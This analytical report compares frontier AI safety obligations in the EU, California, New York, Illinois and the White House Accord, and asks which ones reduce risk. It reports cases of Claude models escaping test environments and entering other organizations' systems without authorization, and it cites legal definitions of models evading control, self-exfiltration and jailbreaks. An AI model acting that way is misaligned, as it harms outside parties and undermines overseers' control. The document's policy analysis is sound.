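# Which Frontier AI Safety Obligations Reduce Risk and Which Are Paperwork

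## What are frontier AI developers required to do?

Frontier AI safety obligations are the duties that governments place on companies building the most capable AI models, and the safety promises those companies make themselves. Nearly all date from 2024 or later. They apply to a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and mostly concern rare and very large harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help or a model that escapes its developer's control.

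A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the computing power spent on training as a proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, according to the full statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU's threshold is ten times lower. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference guide for lab staff, puts it at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, grants a waiver. The EU can also directly designate a model below this threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison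 of nine regimes by the think tank CSIS.

SB 53 places more duties on "large frontier developers," whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer with a model above the compute threshold has only a few duties, such as publishing basic facts about the model and reporting incidents. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

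The same statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

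The EU's list of risks is wider than California's. Kodama and Chen give its four headings as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. CSIS adds that the EU counts damage to infrastructure, rights and the environment. A gang that used a model as a hacking tool, with people directing each step, would come under the EU's cyber heading but apparently outside California's definition, which covers only attacks that the model carries out unsupervised.

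### The instruments and their legal force

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models and covers technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the frontier tier. It requires their providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Both articles are short, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

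artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarizes the ten commitments in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers the Article 55 obligations. A signatory writes a safety framework (commitment 1), identifies systemic risks (2), analyzes them (3) and decides whether they are acceptable (4). It puts safety mitigations (5) and security mitigations (6) in place, submits a report on each model before release (7), assigns responsibility for risk inside the company (8), reports serious incidents (9), and keeps records and publishes summaries where needed (10).

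Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen warn that non-signatories may get more requests for information. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market before then into compliance. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on August 2, 2026. Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

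SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and has applied since January 1, 2026. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers seem to face no fine for ignoring their duties.

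New York and Illinois copied much of this. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from December 2025, and in March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill repeats whole clauses of the California statute, including the one about models "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Both laws will take effect on January 1, 2027.

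The New York and Illinois laws differ from California's mainly in their incident reporting deadlines and, in Illinois, an audit requirement. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Kodama and Chen for New York and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) for Illinois. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and BillTrack50 lists the same amounts for New York.

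Accounts of who enforces the New York law conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine says the state's Department of Financial Services enforces it, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says attorneys general alone enforce all three state laws. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) says the attorney general enforces the law and a new office in the department provides oversight, which is probably right. MultiState also reports that private parties cannot sue under any of the three laws. In California, however, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can go to court.

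Congress has passed no equivalent. The Trump administration opposes state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a preemption clause from a budget bill. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set and discusses a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would turn them into a federal regime.

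Federal AI safety measures are mostly voluntary. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the Accord morally binding and "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but it creates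 no legal requirement and has no penalty.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to have" a committee meet by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and what they will achieve is unknown.

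A separate executive order of June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation is voluntary. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but, according to the Center for American Progress, reportedly declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what participating companies agree to. Also in June, the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public access, though both were available again on July 1. That action applied to one company and set no standing rule for other developers to follow.

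The companies' own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are older than any of these laws. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also center on publishing a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already wrote such documents, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The statute lets the attorney general enforce large developers' frameworks, which the companies could previously have abandoned quietly.

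| Instrument | Whom it binds | Voluntary? | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; Article 55 covers only systemic-risk models | No | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| The Code, safety chapter | Signatories | Yes | European Commission, through the Act | None of its own | August 2025 |
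| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | No | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly as in California | No | Probably the attorney general, with a financial services office overseeing | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly as in California | No | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
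| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Yes | Nobody | None | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadline December 31, 2026 |
| Company frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | In origin, but SB 53 makes them mandatory for large developers | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Varies; enforceable since January 1, 2026 |

### Six families of duty

The instruments differ much more in how binding they are than in what they require, and their duties fall into six groups. Frameworks are standing policies that cover all of a developer's models, while reports and records cover a particular model or period. Capability tests measure whether a model could give serious help with an attack or carry one out. Safeguards and security measures lower risk directly, for example by filtering outputs, limiting access and protecting the model weights (the numbers that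 make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model). Outside checks and incident reporting form one group because both give safety information to people who don't work for the developer. Internal governance covers who in the company answers for risk and what happens to an employee who raises concerns.

| Family | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York | Illinois | Accord | Company frameworks |
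|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | Write, follow and update one; give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly | As California, in more detail | As California | Minimum internal standards for controls | The framework itself |
| Reports and records | Model report before release; keep records ten years | Transparency report at release; summaries of internal-use risk | Transparency report; disclosure statement to the state | Summaries of internal-use risk | Roadmap for controls | The company decides |
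| Capability tests | State-of-the-art evaluations, with lighter ones at set trigger points | As the developer's framework provides; publish a summary | As California | As California | Monitor capabilities in training and deployment | Tests and thresholds of the company's choosing |
| Safeguards and security | Reduce risk to an acceptable level; protect weights against at least non-state attackers and insiders | As the developer's framework provides | As California | As California | Controls against hacking and unintended access | Measures of the company's choosing |
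| Outside checks and incident reporting | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Disclose any use of evaluators; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Disclose any use of evaluators; incidents within 72 hours | Yearly audit; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | Outside auditor; no incident reporting | The company decides |
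| Internal governance | Assigned risk roles; no retaliation against whistleblowers | Anonymous reporting channel; whistleblower protection | Governance practices in the framework | As California, with stronger internal reporting channels | Internal team; board committee | The company decides |

For capability tests and safeguards, the state laws mostly rely on the developer's own framework, while the Code sets its own requirements. The row on outside checks has empty cells because two states dropped the requirement from their bills. New York's bill originally required third-party evaluation, but the clause was removed after fierce opposition. CSIS reports that SB 53 gained a similar clause in July 2025 and lost it before the final text. Of the three states, only Illinois kept the requirement.

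### Duties to act and duties to write

Some of these duties require a developer to act, such as by securing model weights, running a test or holding back a release, while others require it to document something. Only action lowers risk directly. A document can lower risk indirectly, if writing it changes what the company does or if someone reads it and acts on it. Otherwise the duty is paperwork, which takes effort but changes no decision, safeguard or outside check.

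Sorting duties this way is hard because a single clause often holds both kinds. SB 53's central sentence requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Writing and publishing concern a document, while implementing and complying concern conduct, but the conduct required is whatever the document describes. For example, the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but the statute sets no minimum level of protection. Kodama and Chen explain that once a developer has announced its practices, it must follow them or risk a fine. The strength of the legal duty therefore depends on how much protection the developer promises.

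The statute limits how far a developer can exploit this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as a sensible first step, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If a legislature had required particular tests in 2025, they might well be obsolete now. Regulators would also find it hard to judge conduct inside a company without a written standard, and the developer's own promise is the easiest one to obtain.

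The Code requires more action. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and put adequate protections in place to meet it. Under commitment 4, a signatory may proceed with development or release only if it has judged the risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them and include a safety margin. If it does not judge the risks acceptable, it must take corrective steps, which can include withdrawing the model. This is the closest any of the instruments comes to a duty to stop. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains such a clause.

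Both kinds of duty apply to outside testing. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its assessments, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The Code requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, except for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", and recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification. That description is fair, although the auditor will presumably spend much of the time checking the company's compliance with a framework that the company wrote.

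Incident reporting requires more than writing, because a company needs some monitoring to notice incidents in the first place. The Code's final report must also contain a root cause analysis and the corrective measures that the signatory took or recommends. How much work this involves depends on what counts as an incident. Developers must report the theft of model weights within five days in the EU, but in California they must report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result. According to Mascellino, Anthropic disclosed four cases in 2026 in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of them unless someone was physically harmed or a model had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls.

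## How can anyone tell whether an obligation reduces risk?

A safety obligation reduces risk only through its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the obligation and what would have happened without it. Suppose a law requires an outside team to test a model's safeguards before release. To reduce risk, the law has to cause a test, the test has to expose a real weakness, the company has to fix it, and the fix has to work. If the company would have run the same test and made the same fix anyway, the law did not reduce risk.

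### The chain as arithmetic

The chain can be written as a product:

**risk removed = H × p × d × a × e × (1 − c)**

H is the expected harm, in deaths or dollars, if a model has a particular flaw and nobody fixes it. The other letters are probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links having held. The table defines them and gives invented values for two duties: an outside test of safeguards, and a form that the developer files with an agency.

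| Letter | Chance that... | Outside test | Filed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | the model has the flaw | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d | the required activity detects it | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a | someone acts on the finding | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| e | the action works | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | the same fix would have happened without the duty | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | **Risk removed** | **3.8% of H** | **0.06% of H** |

The test reduces expected harm by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × H, or about 0.038H. The flaw is present only 20% of the time, so the expected harm at stake is 0.2H, and the test removes nearly a fifth of it. The form removes about one-sixtieth as much as the test. Nobody knows H, but this comparison doesn't depend on it because both duties are meant to address the same flaw.

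Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the total benefit. If the company is free to ignore the test results and does so, a falls to zero and the benefit disappears, however good the testers are. The smallest factor has the most room to grow, so it is the first place to look when improving a duty. For the form, that factor is detection. If an agency hired people to read the filings closely, d might rise from 0.1 to 0.6. The form would then remove 0.36% of H, which is six times as much as before but still a tenth of what the test removes.

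The most doubtful value in a claimed benefit is usually c, because it is much easier to describe the problem a duty uncovered and the repair that followed than to show that the company wouldn't have found and fixed the problem anyway. If c is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the outside test removes 0.54% of H instead of 3.8%. The next most doubtful value is e, since a company can patch the one attack the testers showed it and leave the model open to a slightly different one.

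Averaging across developers can misstate a law's effect. That effect depends on a × (1 − c), where a is the share of test findings a developer acts on and c is the share of those fixes it would have made without the law. Suppose a careful developer acts on 90% of findings and would have made 90% of those fixes anyway, while a careless one acts on 20% and would have made 10% of those fixes anyway. The formula gives 0.09 for the careful developer and 0.18 for the careless one, an average of 0.135. Putting the average a and the average c into the formula gives 0.275, about twice the true figure. In this example the law does more good at the careless developer, even though that developer ignores most of what the tests find.

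### What the formula leaves out

Some obligations help even when they uncover no flaws. SB 53's penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk may make executives more careful about what they claim, and perhaps about what they do. A developer that expects an outside test may fix a weakness beforehand. The testers then find nothing, and the test looks useless even though it worked. But a test too weak to find anything would also produce a long run of clean results.

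A duty can also supply information for later rules. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment first published, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. On this view, a filing that changes nothing at the company can still be worth having if it leads to a better law later. That is reasonable, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any paperwork, so it is fair to check whether a regulator or legislature has used the filings.

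The formula also can't produce a negative number, though a duty can do net harm. For example, more reporting could raise risk if the people writing the reports would otherwise be testing models.

### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence comes from randomized experiments, in which a comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a relevant experiment that the nonprofit Active Site ran in 2025. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with models.

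If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people against four, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The trial bears mainly on H because it measured how much a model helps a would-be attacker, not what any safety duty prevents. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned a legal duty to some frontier developers and not others, and there are so few developers that such a trial might reveal little.

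A natural comparison uses existing differences, such as a duty that applies in one place but not another. It is weaker than an experiment because the places or companies may differ in other ways. A developer that strengthens a model's safeguards to satisfy the EU may also well sell the same model in Texas. Comparing the two places would then show no difference even if the duty had worked. Release dates do differ, and according to GovAI, companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and UK or not released them there at all. If regulation caused those delays, they are evidence of a drawback, but they don't show that the models were any safer when they arrived.

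The next kind of evidence is a documented change of decision, meaning a record that a company did something different because of what it found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developers then applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is good evidence that people act on test results, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work. It also suggests a high value of c for any law that requires the same tests, since these companies had adopted their frameworks largely by choice.

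Insider testimony is weaker evidence because an employee may own shares in the company or resent it, and may see only a small part of what happens there. But employees may be the only people who know whether the company would have done the required work anyway. Their testimony is probably most useful when it leads to documents that other people can check.

Expert opinion is the weakest grade. An expert who has no data on a link is making an informed guess about it.

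Each grade applies to only one link. A perfect experiment on whether a filter blocks attacks would determine e for that filter but leave c unknown.

### What the expert surveys found

Most of the direct evidence on which duties matter is expert opinion. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of the 92 invited responded. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

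| Highest rated | Mean | Lowest rated | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.9 | Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | Scrutiny between AI companies | 0.7 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.8 | Notify affected parties | 0.9 |
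| Red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 1.8 | Notify the government before deployment | 0.9 |

In Schuett and colleagues' survey, an average of 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and even the least popular statement scored above zero. Such broad agreement does little to distinguish paperwork from obligations whose removal would noticeably raise risk. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they acknowledge that their list of experts probably leaned toward people they knew. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement. Most importantly, the survey was about what companies should do, and someone can favor a practice without believing that it prevents much harm or that companies need a law to make them adopt it.

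A 2024 survey came closer to the right question by asking experts whether measures against systemic risks would be effective and technically feasible. Its organizers chose the experts partly for influential publications and leadership roles, and tried to include a range of countries and institutions. Incident reporting combined with security information sharing ranked highest, with 70% to 91% of the experts judging it effective, depending on the type of risk. Risk assessments before deployment got 70% to 86%, and third-party audits before deployment got 62% to 87%. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was feasible. The effectiveness percentages count experts who expect some effect, so they don't show how large an effect anyone expects.

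Estimating how much an obligation reduces risk requires forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. By this estimate, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the screening rule would apply to DNA and RNA sellers rather than AI companies, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of the jailbreak protections.

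The largest recent survey has the same difficulty in a worse form. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe (for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21% under business as usual and 12% with "pragmatic mitigations." The researchers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The survey is therefore evidence that experts expect some set of measures to help, but it doesn't show how much any particular duty would contribute to the nine-point reduction.

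Experts have also been wrong about the facts behind such estimates. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. Virologists, who presumably knew the most about the lab work, did worst, with a median of 40%. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute survey instead underestimated AI. Most thought it would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Because experts have erred in both directions, we can't correct their views on safety duties with a simple adjustment.

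### Why better evidence is scarce

Catastrophes are so rare that researchers can learn almost nothing about whether an obligation works by counting them. If the epidemic forecasts above were exactly right, the measures would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would raise the chance of a decade without such an epidemic from 88% to 96%. A quiet decade would therefore be weak evidence that the measures had worked. Researchers have to look at earlier links in the causal chain instead, such as the flaws that a test found or the releases that a company held back.

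Another difficulty is that careful companies tend to adopt safety practices first. If companies with frameworks have fewer accidents than those without, the frameworks may be the cause, or the companies' caution may explain both the frameworks and the fewer accidents. A law that covers every large developer removes this bias but leaves no comparison group. The staggered start dates of the state laws may eventually help a little.

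Developers also hold most of the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer knows what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders can't recreate the evidence because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing everything isn't a solution either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes giving outside auditors access to non-public information, warns that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

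In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of safety frameworks "uncertain" and find only limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world. Outsiders have made few assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standardized external audits. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. In February 2026, it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws, including SB 53, would affect risk.

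This lack of evidence does not show that frameworks fail. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019), a paper on workplace safety, defines safety work as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury itself. It argues that because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, evidence of safety work takes its place. A company that can't show which accidents it prevented can still show its manuals and training records. Similarly, a developer's published framework is evidence of safety work, but it doesn't show whether the model is any less dangerous.

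Rae and Provan argue that an organization still needs such work, because without it the organization could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its main business. Companies therefore have a reason to do safety work whether or not it prevents harm, which is a reason not to treat their support for a duty as evidence that the duty works. In the 2023 survey, employees of AI companies rated the 50 practices higher on average than academics did.

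Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety and the social side of safety. These professionals found it harder to do physical safety work, such as changing the work environment, and often could not state an objective for their tasks. If frontier developers are similar, their safety staff may find it easier to finish a report than to get a release postponed, but this is a guess based on other industries.

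Regulators can make the same substitution. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session at the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, inspectors had to consider what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of changing frontline work. A law that enforces a developer's framework rests on a similar hope that the framework will change how the developer works in practice.

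Safety researchers use "safety clutter" to mean procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes this definition, which is close to what "paperwork" means for AI duties. Clutter can also do harm beyond wasting time. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study in which construction workers said that safety work took attention and time on site away from real protection. A field leader complained that the paperwork "does not let me be onsite." Some of the clutter had become wasteful only because of how companies carried out the underlying duty, so abolishing the duty would not always be the right response.

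Administrative duties can be tested one by one. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial, begun in 2019, of five administrative safety controls at an Australian water utility. The trial found that cards prompting workers to stop and think before a task were ineffective and should be dropped. Work permits created a lot of clutter but were worth keeping, with caution. Inductions and pre-start meetings only needed their generic content removed.

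## Do safety frameworks change what developers do?

A safety framework could be a much longer version of the water utility's stop-and-think cards. Most of the evidence on whether frameworks change what people do comes from two companies. An insider at Anthropic has described what the company's framework did and did not achieve. OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026 when it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's framework.

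### How an if-then framework works

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and lists the safeguards it must have once a model reaches that threshold. Until those safeguards are ready, the developer may not release the model, and perhaps may not train it further. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have filters that block such help and must protect the model's weights from theft.

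Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted one. Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

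The logic depends on two measurements, one of the danger and one of the protection, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain. It can be written as a rule:

**if C ≥ T, then S must be at least M; if S < M, pause**

C is the model's measured capability and T is the threshold. S is the measured strength of the safeguards, and M is the minimum strength needed at T. The developer should choose M so that the remaining risk stays below a level stated in advance. It should set T low enough to leave a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

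The rule can fail in three ways, and Anthropic has run into all of them. The threshold may be too vague to tell whether a model has reached it, the tests may measure the capability badly, and the company may rewrite the rule before it has to deliver the mitigation.

### An insider's account of Anthropic's policy

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of the policy. The day Anthropic released it, February 24, 2026, he published a long personal account of what the earlier versions had achieved. He had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He was therefore judging a policy that he had helped invent and his employer had adopted, and arguing for a replacement he had spent a year promoting. But he also saw far more of the policy's effects than any outsider.

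Karnofsky hoped above all that frameworks would act as forcing functions, public goals that make an organization finish work it would otherwise put off. As his best example, he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons without something very much like its safety framework. Researchers worked on classifiers, which scan requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the framework created pressure to do so.

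Much of the work was putting the classifiers into use. Engineers had to build them into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that offer Anthropic's models on other platforms to run the same classifiers. These people had different bosses and other priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal with the leadership's backing, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work.

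This testimony is evidence about *c*, the chance that the company would have done the same thing anyway. The mechanism is specific and believable, but the testimony is still one employee's judgment about what would have happened without the policy. Anthropic also reports that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Its policy may have influenced them, or developers may have been likely to build such filters anyway. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

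Karnofsky considers the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He calls those limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop a sophisticated employee with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, while others had a much easier standard in mind.

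Karnofsky thinks the higher thresholds worked badly. People generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. The goal was too remote to create urgency, but the prospect of a pause or slowdown was serious enough to affect how people assessed risk. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

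An employee's admission that his company felt pressure to play down danger is normally strong evidence because it embarrasses the employer, but this one deserves somewhat less weight because it also supports the revision he was defending. The mechanism is still plausible. In the formula from the previous section, a severe consequence should raise *a*, the chance that the company acts on a finding, but it may lower *d*, the chance that the company recognizes the problem. Suppose a mild consequence gives a *d* of 0.6 and an *a* of 0.5, while a severe one gives 0.3 and 0.9. With these invented values, the product falls from 0.30 to 0.27, so the stricter rule would do slightly less good.

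Karnofsky also wanted frameworks to serve as a testbed for regulation, and to some extent they did. California, New York and the EU now require developers to have one. He thinks no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. That understates the acceptable-risk rule in the EU's Code, but signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the law does not set the point at which a company must stop.

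He reports some success with his remaining goal, wider agreement about the risks. When models scored higher on dangerous-capability evaluations, companies responded by acknowledging more risk and investing more in safeguards. But Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before the longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act.

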